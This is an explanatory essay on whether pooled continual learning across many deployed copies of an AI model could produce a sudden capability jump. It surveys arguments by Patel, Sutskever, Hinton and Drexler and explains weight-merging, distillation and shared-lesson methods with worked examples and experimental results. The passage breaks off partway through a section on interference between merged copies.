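# Would pooled learning across many AI copies cause a capability jump?

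## What is the claim, and what would have to be true?

Pooled learning means combining what many running copies of one AI model learn from their work so that all the copies benefit. The chatbots and software agents that companies sell today do not learn this way. Every copy uses the same fixed set of numbers, and whatever it learns during a task is lost afterwards unless somebody saves it. Some writers expect this to change. They argue that one model will then in effect practise every job in the economy at the same time, and that its abilities could rise abruptly without any new algorithm. Whether they are right depends partly on engineering, but also on who controls the experience and how quickly it accumulates.

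### Frozen weights and saved notes

A language model is a large network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start as random values. In training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each batch of attempts a program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later rounds of training, called reinforcement learning (RL), score whole answers and strengthen whatever produced the good ones. After training, what the model has learned is stored in its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, equates learning with updating the weights. By that standard, learning stops at release, because the developer freezes them.

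There are good reasons to freeze a model's weights after training. A network that learns new material tends to overwrite the old, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And if a model adjusted itself after every conversation, anyone who talked to it could change how it behaves. Hostile users, as Transformer points out, could easily make it racist.

The developer then loads the frozen weights onto many machines. Each running instance is a copy, and all copies of a model start with identical weights. One may be drafting a lease while another looks for a bug in a payroll program. They differ only in their context, the text and other input available to a copy while it works.

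Products that appear to remember their users save facts about them in a database and put the relevant ones into the context next time, leaving the weights unchanged. A saved note can hold an address exactly, and anyone with access can delete it, but a copy has to reread it each time and can use only what somebody put into words. A change in the weights works without any reading. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained models on invented news events set between 2030 and 2035, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported. With their method, Llama 3.1, an open model, reached 73.67% accuracy on questions about those events, against 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. But the retrained models sometimes did worse than an ordinary database lookup on exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed.

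Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after release, without forgetting earlier skills. As of late October 2026 there was no clear public sign that any developer routinely updates a general model's weights from deployment, but laboratories say little about their training methods, so this is weak evidence that none does. On 27 October 2026 Google researchers Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni described a "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input, moves what it recently learned into slower-changing weights and then rehearses on examples it generates. They tested it on translation into a series of languages new to the model, which forgot the earlier languages under ordinary retraining but lost almost nothing with the sleep method. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats this as a design that might ship,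 though no product used it yet.

A start-up called Trajectory already sells a narrower form of learning from deployment. Inc. Russia lists the legal-software company Harvey among its clients. Customers connect an open model to their work applications, and the platform automatically retrains the model on feedback from use. Each customer gets a fork, a version of the model with weights changed for that customer alone, so the learning does not feed one general model that everybody shares.

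### Patel's claim and Sutskever's version

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts an interview podcast about AI, gave the argument its current form. In most of his June 2025 essay, he argues that AI will take longer to transform office work than many of his guests believe. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work, and he rated them five out of ten. The tools did not improve with practice, whereas his human editors did, because they noticed small things and thought about what his audience liked. He compared teaching a model by rewriting its instructions to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

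Patel also expects closing this gap to have large effects. When a person learns a job, only that one worker improves. AI models, he wrote, could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so that one AI would be learning every job in the world. Such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", without further algorithmic progress. He called this improvement through ordinary work a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, as distinct from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate progress by improving AI software inside the developer's data centres.

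He did not expect it to happen suddenly. Laboratories have an incentive to release innovations early, so he thought a broken version of continual learning would appear first and give plenty of warning. He gave a 50% chance that, by 2032, an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that he gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because AI systems that outperform human programmers would speed up the research. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning within 2026.

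In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the lack of continual learning limits models as much as Patel claims. A context can hold hundreds of thousands of words, including worked examples of the style a user wants, and a copy can write its own tools. Much of what frustrated Patel seemed to Mowshowitz to come from a lack of skill in using the models. If he is right, better notes will provide some of the gain Patel expects from continual learning before any weights change, and any later jump will be smaller.

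Patel put his argument to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In his own version, Sutskever imagines releasing a system like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, eager but ignorant, who is sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. He rejected the picture of superintelligence as a finished mind that already knows every job, pointing out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. When Patel restated this view as a mind that can learn to do every job, Sutskever agreed.

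It was Patel, though, who described copies learning all the jobs at once and combining the results, and who asked whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Sutskever answered a somewhat different question. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible but its pace was hard to predict, because the world is big, its parts move at different speeds, and regulation might hold deployment back. Patel later pressed him on whether the first company with such a learner could put a copy into every job. Sutskever conceded that this was a valid argument, but said it was his "strong intuition" that things would not go that way. He expects rivals to produce something similar after a while, and companies then to specialise. If one firm has spent heavily on becoming excellent at litigation, its competitors have a reason to specialise in something else.

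Sutskever's argument is a weak rebuttal because it rests on an analogy with markets and evolution, and it is more about who captures the gains than whether they exist. But it does mean we shouldn't count him as a believer in Patel's explosion. He estimated that the human-like learner itself was five to twenty years away.

### Why copies might share what people cannot

The best-known argument that copies could pool their learning comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) argues that a system exploiting the quirks of its particular hardware, as a brain does, cannot pass its connection strengths to another system, because they would not work on different hardware. Its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, unless another system has learned to mimic its outputs, which is slow. Digital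 copies of one model can share what they learn directly, because a given weight plays the same role in every copy. Thousands of copies can each study a different dataset and work out how to change their weights, and then all of them can adopt the average change.

Hinton estimates that a spoken sentence carries roughly 100 bits of information, as reported by Jason vs the Noise (2026). A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their connection strengths, which is as much as ten billion sentences. His figure for speech is reasonable, since alexiglad's *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits a second, so a 100-bit sentence would last about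 two seconds. At that rate, a trillion bits would take 530 to 810 years of nonstop talking. Hinton also gives an example, in lecture notes headed *Hinton*, in which 10,000 copies each take a different course and then average their connection strengths, after which every copy knows all 10,000 courses.

These figures measure how much the copies can transmit, but they are a poor guide to how much is worth transmitting. A trillion bits of weight changes may contain far less than a trillion bits of knowledge, since many of the changes may be noise or repeat what other copies found. A good speaker, by contrast, picks sentences that the listener needs. Hinton also describes copies that average their changes and so return to identical weights after every exchange. Copies that had spent six months learning in different jobs would have drifted apart, and his comparison does not establish whether averaging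 would still work for them.

The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences* notes that Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola wrote in 2012 about "mind coalescence", the merging of previously separate minds. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, imagines a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. This closely resembles Patel's idea, but Bostrom had data files in mind, which is closer to a shared filing system than to a single set of merged weights. He also warned that direct transfer requires standard formats, so not just any two machine minds could swap high-level content.

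Small working systems soon followed. Google's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (2016) describes several robots that pooled their successes and failures to build one shared model of a skill, such as opening a door.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, quantified the idea. If N agents do similar work and send their experience to a central training process, experience accumulates N times as fast. With 10,000 agents, a year of one agent's experience comes in every 53 minutes. The training cost per agent also falls to 1/N. Mistakes become rarer too, because if the developer corrects a new kind of error promptly after it first appears, any particular agent has at most a 1/N chance of being the one to encounter it. Using self-driving cars as his main example, Drexler argued that a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with one whose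 software learned from the whole fleet.

Drexler's cars do not learn on the job. They report back to the developer, who trains the next version and tests it before release. He also limited the advantage to agents that share similar tasks. He saw no compelling case for a single system trained on everything from driving to witty conversation, because skills then transferred poorly even between similar video games. Patel keeps Drexler's arithmetic but drops the restriction to similar tasks. He has some reason to drop it, because we now know from language models that one network can learn a great many things at once. Sutskever observed in the interview that more pre-training (the initial training on vast amounts of text) made models better at everything, more or less uniformly. It is still unknown whether experience from a thousand different jobs would improve models in the same way.

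### Five premises

Set out in steps, the argument for a jump needs all of the following to hold.

1. Copies learn on the job, so that experience in deployment improves them lastingly.
2. The developer can combine what they learn without serious loss.
3. Each copy adds something useful to the others.
4. The developer may use the experience, given the law and its customers' terms.
5. The gain arrives faster than earlier progress did, and faster than rivals can imitate it.

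Learning on the job requires more than lasting memory. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encountered, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn new things without overwriting what it already knew. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thinks the gap between models and people is one of degree. Today's models are worse than people at reliably judging whether they have done something well. They are also less sample-efficient, meaning they need more experience to reach the same level of skill. They are improving in both respects.

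Greenblatt also gives the strongest reason to take the whole argument seriously. He estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and he expected in 2025 that training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,000 lifetimes. A machine that learned as efficiently as a talented person and ran on as little computation as the brain would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He concludes, however, that machines will either learn less efficiently than people or use far more computation on each lesson. If each lesson takes that much computation, the rise Patel describes might be slow.

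Suppose copies do learn, but their learning can't be combined. The developer would then have separate forks, one good at conveyancing and another at payroll. The argument would partly survive, because the developer could still run ten thousand copies of the conveyancing fork and send each request to the right specialist. Together, the forks could do every job for which a fork existed, but no single model could apply the lessons of one job to another.

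This is why it matters so much how useful each copy is to the others. "One AI that learns every job" can mean a model with a very long list of separate skills, each at the level of a good human worker. It can also mean a model that is better at each job because it has done the others, for example a model that gives better tax advice because it has run a small shop. The first kind of model would be worth an enormous amount of money and, strictly speaking, is enough to satisfy Patel's word "functionally". But superintelligence in the stronger sense, performance beyond that of the best people in a given field, needs either transfer between jobs or far more practice at each job than any person gets. More copies do not guarantee either. When Patel asked what copying Sutskever himself would achieve, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because you want people who think differently. Copies in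 different jobs would at least have different experiences, though ten thousand copies answering similar customer complaints may have much the same ones.

Pooled learning requires permission to use the copies' experience, a condition that is easy to overlook because it isn't technical. A law firm that pays to have a model learn its way of reading contracts may not want a rival to use that knowledge. If customers insist on keeping the lessons in their own forks of the model, those lessons can't be pooled, however good the merging method is.

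If we keep the other premises but drop the one about speed, the total gain is just as large, but it need not be a capability jump, which is a gain that puts capability well above its earlier trend within a short time. Suppose, hypothetically, that pooled learning is worth three years of ordinary AI progress in total. If that gain arrives within six months, capability advances by three and a half years' worth in that time, seven times the usual pace, which would be obvious. If it builds up over six years, as customers sign up and the merging slowly improves, capability advances by nine years' worth in that time. That is one and a half times the usual pace, which would be hard to distinguish at first from a run of good research.

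If several companies get pooled learning to work within a few months of one another, the field may still jump, but no single model would end up far ahead. Instead of one AI that has learned every job, there would be four or five, each with a share of the customers and therefore of the experience. The pace of the gain depends mostly on the early stages. Patel expects the first version to be broken. Kokotajlo expects developers to add training runs on job data every week, then every day, and eventually replace this makeshift method with something more elegant. Either way, the gain would be small at first, and a jump would have to come later, once the method begins to work well and many copies are already in use to supply it with experience.

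## How could many copies combine what they learn?

Kokotajlo's stopgap of frequent training runs on job data would already pool what the copies learn, because the developer would train one model on records of all the copies' work. Developers could also train the copies separately and combine the resulting weights, train one model to imitate many specialists, or share written lessons among the copies without changing their weights. Some of these methods have produced large language models. Others have worked only in a game or on test questions, or exist only as proposals.

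### Train one model on everyone's records

Each copy works with frozen weights and logs what the user asked, what the copy did, and any sign of whether it succeeded. The developer collects the logs, throws out the useless ones, mixes in older training data so that the model doesn't forget what it learned before, trains a new version in the data centre and distributes it. The self-driving cars in Drexler's example improve this way.

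The logs are small enough to move easily. A copy that handles a million tokens (words or parts of words) a day produces roughly four megabytes of text. A model with ten billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up twenty gigabytes, or five thousand times as much. The harder parts are training on the logs and getting permission to use them, since they contain whatever customers told the copy.

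Developers can also spread the training itself over many machines without losing anything, which is how they normally train large language models. Training relies on the gradient, a list showing how much the model's error would rise if each weight increased slightly. The program uses it to decide how to shift the weights at each step. Suppose N copies hold the same weights and each has m examples of its own. Copy k calculates gₖ, its average gradient over those m examples. Then the copies average their results:

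(1/N) × Σₖ gₖ = (1/(N × m)) × (sum of the gradients for all N × m examples)

The two sides are equal because each gₖ is a sum divided by m, and averaging the N gradients adds those sums and also divides by N. The right-hand side is the gradient a single machine would get from the combined data. If every copy then takes the same step, their weights remain identical and they can repeat the procedure, so the whole run matches a single run on all the copies' examples. If some copies have more examples than others, each gradient counts in proportion to its copy's share of the examples.

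The equality holds only if all the copies calculate their gradients at the same weights, so they must exchange gradients after every step. A gradient has one number for each weight, so it is as large as the model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a ten-billion-weight model that takes a step every 0.8 seconds, and found that the machines would need links of about 105 gigabits a second to spend even half their time computing instead of waiting. Connections that fast exist inside data centres, but copies scattered around the world could not share gradients this way.

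### Train apart, then average the weights

Federated averaging, which dates from 2017, lets the copies go longer without contact. They start with identical weights, and each one trains for many steps on its own examples. Each then sends in its weights, and a server combines them:

new w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × wₖ

Copies can combine what they learn by averaging their weights, while the examples stay with the copies that used them. Each copy's value for a weight counts in proportion to the number of examples that copy used. If one copy has used 3,000 examples and arrived at 0.40, and another has used 1,000 and arrived at 0.60, the new value is 0.45. Every copy then adopts the new weights, and the next round begins.

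Averaging the weights of copies that trained separately is not the same as training one model on their combined data. In a model with a single weight, for example, one copy's error might be (w − 10)², which is lowest at 10, and the other's 9w², which is lowest at 0 but rises nine times as steeply. Training on both sets of data together would settle at 1. If each copy trains to its own best value first, the average is 5, where the combined error is nearly three times as high. The average is worse because it ignores how strongly each copy's error depends on the weight. Averaging often, before the copies' weights have moved far apart, can limit the damage.

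How often is often enough? Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that small language models could manage with one exchange every 500 steps. Their method, whose name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, changes how the server uses what it receives. It subtracts each copy's weights from the weights that all of them started the round with, and averages the differences:

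Δ = (1/k) × Σᵢ (w − wᵢ)

Subtracting Δ from w would give the plain average. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and applies momentum, so the shared model moves further in directions that recur across successive rounds. Plain averaging did noticeably worse in the DiLoCo tests. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025) notes that with only one step between exchanges and no momentum, the method is roughly ordinary gradient sharing. Developers can therefore choose any frequency of exchange, from constant to rare, but learning slows as exchanges become rarer.

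In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues first trained a model with 150 million weights for 24,000 steps. Eight copies then trained for another 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds of 500. The final model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A single copy that trained for the same number of steps reached 16.23, and eight machines that shared gradients at every step reached 15.30. When the researchers lengthened each round from 50 steps to 1,000, perplexity rose by only 2.9%.

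They also sorted web text into clusters of similar pages and gave each copy its own cluster. By the end of training, the result was about as good as with a random split. That is encouraging for pooled learning, but all the copies were learning the same task, predicting the next token of web pages. Copies with different jobs, such as settling insurance claims and reviewing software, differ in what counts as a good answer as well as in what they read. Adding copies stopped helping fairly soon. Sixteen copies reached 14.91, while 64 copies, with four times as much data and computation, reached 14.96.

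Each copy trained for 500 steps between exchanges, at about half a million tokens per step, so it went through some 262 million tokens before sharing what it had learned. A deployed copy handling a million tokens a day would take almost nine months to see as many. The comparison is loose, because a copy that learns a job in weeks has to change more per token than a model in pre-training. Still, it suggests that deployed copies would not need constant contact.

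The copies in DiLoCo's main experiment together used eight times as much data as a single copy. Charles and colleagues instead divided a fixed amount of data among the copies, so their results show how infrequent averaging itself affects error. With eight copies exchanging every 30 steps, error was 3.9% higher than with ordinary gradient sharing for a model of 35 million weights, and 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger models did slightly better than with gradient sharing. But it is not clear that the gap keeps shrinking as models grow. With four copies, error was 0.18% higher at four billion weights and 0.29% higher at ten billion, though the researchers had predicted the training settings for those two models instead of tuning them. Making exchanges rarer also raised error less in larger models. With exchanges every 300 steps, the ten-billion-weight model would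 need a link of half a gigabit a second to keep its machines busy half the time, compared with 105 gigabits a second for ordinary gradient sharing.

Google researchers then removed two practical obstacles. DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so the connection must cope with a large burst. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) splits the model into pieces, sends them at different times and lets training continue while they travel. All the copies still had to keep pace with one another until *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which lets each copy run at its own speed. Each piece comes up for merging every 24 steps, and the server uses whichever copies have reported. It counts each copy in proportion to

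tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken),

so a copy that has done more since its last update has more influence. A copy that drops out can rejoin later. Deployed copies would need something like this, because some would be busy and others idle or offline.

A model with five billion weights, trained on eight groups of chips, averaged 69.8 on text questions, against 70.1 with standard training. The researchers also simulated frequent hardware failures on a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Their system spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for standard training, and its scores held up. Merging too soon can weaken the model. In one experiment with chips of different speeds, the model averaged 25.7 on image tests when the server merged as soon as any one copy reported, compared with 37.6 when it waited for all eight. Waiting briefly for more copies raised the score to 37.0.

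*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest run, which took place outside the big laboratories. Participants across the internet trained a model with 72 billion weights, and no central authority decided who could join. They exchanged updates infrequently and compressed them more than 146-fold. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, reports that one exchange took 12 seconds on average for a model with eight billion weights.

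Copies may not need a central server. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), each copy exchanges updates with randomly chosen peers. With eight copies of a model with 551 million weights, two peers per copy were enough to match the reference run. *SPICE* (2026) finds that when the connection is slow, sending a few values to many peers works better than sending many values to a few peers.

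For copies at work, hardware would probably cost more than communication. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the machine must also store gradients and running averages for every weight. Each participant in the 72-billion-weight run used eight Nvidia B200 chips. As long as all copies are identical, a server can load the weights once and use them to answer many users. Once the copies differ, each needs its own set of weights, or at least its own add-on to a shared set.

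### Add up the changes

DiLoCo's copies return to identical weights after every exchange. Task arithmetic works on forks that have finished training, even if their owners never coordinated, as long as they all started from the same model. For each fork, the developer subtracts the original weights from the new ones, then adds all the changes to the original:

merged w = w₀ + λ × Σₖ (wₖ − w₀)

Here w₀ is the original value and λ scales the changes. If a weight starts at 0.50, and a conveyancing fork moves it to 0.56 and a payroll fork to 0.48, the changes are +0.06 and −0.02. With λ = 1 the merged value is 0.54, and with λ = ½ it is 0.52, the average of the two forks. In general, setting λ to one divided by the number of forks gives the average, and a larger λ preserves more of each change.

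Owners train their forks separately and send the finished weights, or the changes to them, only once. Merging then takes one subtraction and one addition per weight for each fork. Most of the work is trying different values of λ and testing the results. Practitioners do merge language models this way, though usually only a handful at a time.

Merging becomes harder with thousands of forks. Suppose one copy in 10,000 has learned something useful, while the other 9,999 have moved the same weights in random directions by about the same amount. Averaging shrinks the useful change to a ten-thousandth of its size. Adding up the changes at full strength preserves the useful one, but the random ones only partly cancel, and their sum is about 100 times as large (the square root of 9,999). Changing λ doesn't help, because it scales the useful and random changes equally. Hinton's 10,000 copies, each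 taking a different course, would have this problem if they merged only once at the end. This is less of a problem if different jobs change different weights, because the random changes then fall on weights the useful change doesn't affect.

Repeated exchanges also help. If one copy's data could correct a mistake in the shared model, that copy's gradient will push towards the correction in every round until the mistake is fixed, while random changes tend to cancel over time. A single merge has no later rounds in which this can happen. Douillard and colleagues point out that DiLoCo with one round and plain averaging is the same as a known method for merging finished models, and they consider a single exchange at the end of training worse than regular exchanges. They also cite earlier work suggesting that larger models suffer less interference when their weights are averaged.

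### Distil the specialists into one model

Distillation trains one model to match the predictions of others, so their weights don't have to be combined. The developer gives a specialist, the teacher, a task from its own field and records the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights of a second model, the student, until its probabilities match. If a conveyancing specialist gives "freehold" a 90% chance of coming next in some document and the student gives it 20%, training has to raise the student's figure. With many specialists, each one teaches its own field to the same student. Because the student learns only from their predictions, the specialists can differ from it in size and design. But the student must learn everything again from examples. Hinton had this in mind when he contrasted slow mimicry with the direct sharing of weights.

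Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* relays a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge for pooling what deployed agents learn. Agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind model", which would distil it in batches. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a general reasoning core and the skills its job requires.

Patel gives no details, but a rough calculation suggests that the amount of training data could be manageable. If 10,000 specialists each demonstrated 1,000 tasks, at 10,000 tokens per task, the student would train on 100 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, or 150 times as many. However, 1,000 demonstrations may not be enough to teach the student a job.

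The hive mind also needs agents that have learned something. Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, explains why context alone isn't enough. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token it reads, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Those weights, by contrast, hold only 0.075 bits per training token. Patel thinks learning on the job must involve similar compression that keeps insights and drops the transcript.

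He describes a technique called on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher and the student are the same model. After a long working session, the copy's context is full of what it has seen and tried. That copy is the teacher. The student is the model without the context. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The student attempts a real task and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher reads the same answer and, at each token, calculates the probabilities it would have given with the benefit of its context.
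3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

In symbols, training reduces the sum over all tokens t of

D(student's probabilities given x and y₁…yₜ₋₁, teacher's probabilities given c, x and y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, c is the context from the session, y is the student's own answer and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the student itself, so it receives corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. Over many tasks, the student comes to behave as if it had the context, without having to read it.

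Patel thinks the method has two advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning. It doesn't need a test of whether the answer was right, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for a whole attempt. He also prefers it to training the model to reproduce the session's transcript, since people don't get better at their jobs by memorising each day word for word. He expects the method to make small, targeted changes to the weights and leave older skills mostly intact.

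One weakness is that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer follows from that mistake, so the teacher's comments on the rest are of little use. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the error onwards. A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher picked up from its context. If reading its own notes didn't make the teacher better at the job, distillation won't make the student better either. The student will also learn any false conclusions the teacher drew.

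Patel's other idea, which he calls dreaming and considers much more speculative, is meant to get more practice out of little experience. The model would simulate situations it had encountered at work, try different strategies in them and train on whatever succeeded. His example is EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. In that time, the program would also have played dozens of imagined moves for every real one. Patel expects dreaming to use huge amounts of computation. An office is also far harder to simulate than an Atari game, and any mistake in the simulation would become part of the training. Behrouz and Mirrokni's "sleep" phase is more modest, since it involves only rehearsal.

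Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the base model would distil the week's lessons by one of these methods or another, and every user would benefit. But a single thumbs up would let through any mistake the user hadn't noticed. The idea is also hard to reconcile with Patel's argument elsewhere in the essay that the details of a particular workplace "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run". If most of what a copy learns in a week is that kind of detail, it belongs in the customer's fork, and the shared model would gain only the more general lessons.

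Distilling one language model into another is routine, but a hive mind that learns from thousands of working agents is still only a proposal. Patel's essays offer arguments but no experiments.

### Share lessons and leave the weights alone

Copies can also write down what they learn for others to read. Nobody has to train the model that does the work, and the lessons can pass between models with completely different weights. Written lessons have the same drawback as the notes in Patel's saxophone example.

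*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach in the building game Minecraft. Groups of three agents, starting with no stored knowledge, explored separate copies of the same game world for 30 game days. At the end of each day, each agent sorted its experience into private memories, such as the location of its camp, and lessons that might help others. Every two days, a language model merged the group's lessons into a shared store. It combined duplicates, noted when several agents had confirmed a claim, and tried to resolve contradictions by checking whether the conflicting claims applied under different conditions. Agents also wrote small programs, for tasks like mining, that the others could run unchanged.

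The researchers ran ten groups under each condition. The hardest goals were obtaining obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava, and using it to build a portal to a region called the Nether.

| Condition | Deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Agents in the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, with merged lessons shared | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
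| Memory, nothing shared | 17.4 | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Memory, with lessons shared unedited | 17.6 | 14 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| No memory | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement in survival came from each agent's own memory, and sharing added little. Sharing may have helped with the hardest goals, but six agents against two is a small difference, and agents in the same group are not independent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs per condition are too few to show which component mattered.

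Between 62% and 65% of the programs the agents ran came from another agent. The three agents wrote similar numbers of programs, so picking at random would give about two-thirds. This means they used other agents' programs almost as readily as their own.

Agents seem to have done worse with unedited lessons than with none, at least at getting diamond tools. The researchers suspect that several versions of the same failure crowded out the rule that would have prevented it. Two agents had the complete procedure for making obsidian, followed it for days and still failed.

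The lessons helped a different model. When the researchers gave the stored lessons and programs that one model had built up to new agents running on a weaker model, seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started from nothing. But the full system of memory and sharing processed about 4.2 times as much text as agents without memory and took 1.6 times as long.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCon*, tested shared lessons on more practical material: documents, charts, diagrams and maps. Their system stores written advice together with the relevant part of an image. One small model, with two billion weights, revises the notes after each attempt. Another of the same size sorts them into a tree, condenses related lessons into general rules and finds the right ones for a new question. The larger models that answer the questions stay unchanged.

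The researchers built each store from 1,000 practice questions and tested it on 4,538 others from eleven benchmarks. Average scores rose by 1.7 to 4.9 points, depending on which model answered and which agent software it used. A store built with one model raised another model's average by 3.2 points. Individual results varied widely, and in one set-up the score on a benchmark of multi-page documents fell from 79.5 to 66.1.

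The test closest to pooled learning used two agent programs, Codex and DeepSeek-Harness. One program built a store of lessons, the other used it and added lessons from another 1,000 questions, and the first then took the tests again. Codex gained 2.1 points when it was the first program, and DeepSeek-Harness gained 3.2 when the roles were reversed. But the enlarged store drew on twice as many questions, so some or all of the gain may have come from having more lessons, regardless of which program added them. On one benchmark where Codex was already the better program, its score fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after DeepSeek-Harness added to its store.

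Organisation mattered here too. On the same benchmark, Codex scored 57.1 without any store, 52.2 with the lessons in a flat list and 67.3 with the tree. As in Minecraft, having a pile of raw lessons was worse than having none. The problem would presumably get worse with thousands of contributors, since a copy can read only so much before each task. In *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026), three different language models share written reflections on their failures, and each makes room in a full memory by discarding the oldest. A store shared across a whole economy would need a much better way of deciding what to keep.

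The table sets out what each method requires and how far researchers have taken it.

| Method | What travels | Where the learning happens | Main cost | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | Logs of work, or gradients after every step | Developer's data centre | Training and permission; very fast links if gradients travel | Standard for large language models, though mostly on data from other sources |
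| Separate training, then averaging | Weights or changes to them, typically every few dozen to few hundred steps | Each copy | Hardware that can train as well as run every copy | Pre-training of language models with up to 72 billion weights; not yet copies that learned different jobs |
| Task arithmetic | Finished weights or changes, once | Each fork | Little for the merge; testing afterwards | Fine-tuned language models, usually a handful at a time |
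| Distillation | Specialists' predictions | Each specialist, then the shared model | Running every specialist and training the student | One language model imitating another; the hive mind is a proposal, and dreaming has a precedent only in games |
| Shared lessons | Text, images and small programs | A store outside the models | Organising the store, and extra reading for every task | Large language models, but only in Minecraft and on test questions |

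## Does combining damage what each copy learned?

Combining can damage what each copy learned, both when copies average their weights and when they share written lessons. Whether developers can prevent the damage depends on its cause.

Interference occurs when learning or storing something for one task reduces skill in another. It can happen in different ways, which need different remedies. A model can forget earlier lessons, so one that learns payroll in March and conveyancing in April may be worse at payroll by May. Copies can also conflict. If a payroll copy and a conveyancing copy shift the same weight while learning during the same week, the merged value may serve neither of them well. A lesson can also survive intact but do harm because a copy applies it in the wrong place. "Compare every figure with last month's" is good advice for payroll but pointless in a property sale.

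### Copies that learn at the same time

The simplest damage is dilution. If one copy in 100 moves a weight by 1 and the rest leave it unchanged, plain averaging moves the shared weight by only 0.01.

How much this matters depends on the other 99 copies. If the weight has no effect on their work, repeated rounds slowly move it toward the value that the one copy learned. It gets halfway there after 69 rounds and nine-tenths of the way after 230. But if the other 99 work best with the weight at its old value, and have time in each round to restore it, the average will be 0.01 after every round.

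The second case may not be damage. If every copy's error rises equally steeply as the weight moves away from that copy's best value, then 0.01 also gives the lowest total error. A developer who trained one model on all the copies' records would get the same value. The merge has therefore worked properly, with the one copy outweighed by the rest.

So we need a way to separate what the merging method loses from what the jobs themselves make unavoidable. Take a model with a single weight w. Copy A's error is ½w², which is lowest at 0. Copy B's is ½ × 9(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and rises nine times as steeply. There are three ways to serve both jobs:

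| Approach | Weight | A's error | B's error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train separately, then average | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| Train one model on both jobs | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.225 |
| Keep two forks | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging gives a mean error of 0.625. Of this, 0.400 comes from the merging method, because training on both jobs together would have avoided it. The remaining 0.225 comes from real disagreement between the jobs, and no method that uses a single value of w can remove it. Joint training has a much lower mean error, but A does worse under it than under plain averaging, because B's error is much more sensitive to w. A customer in A's position might reasonably prefer plain averaging.

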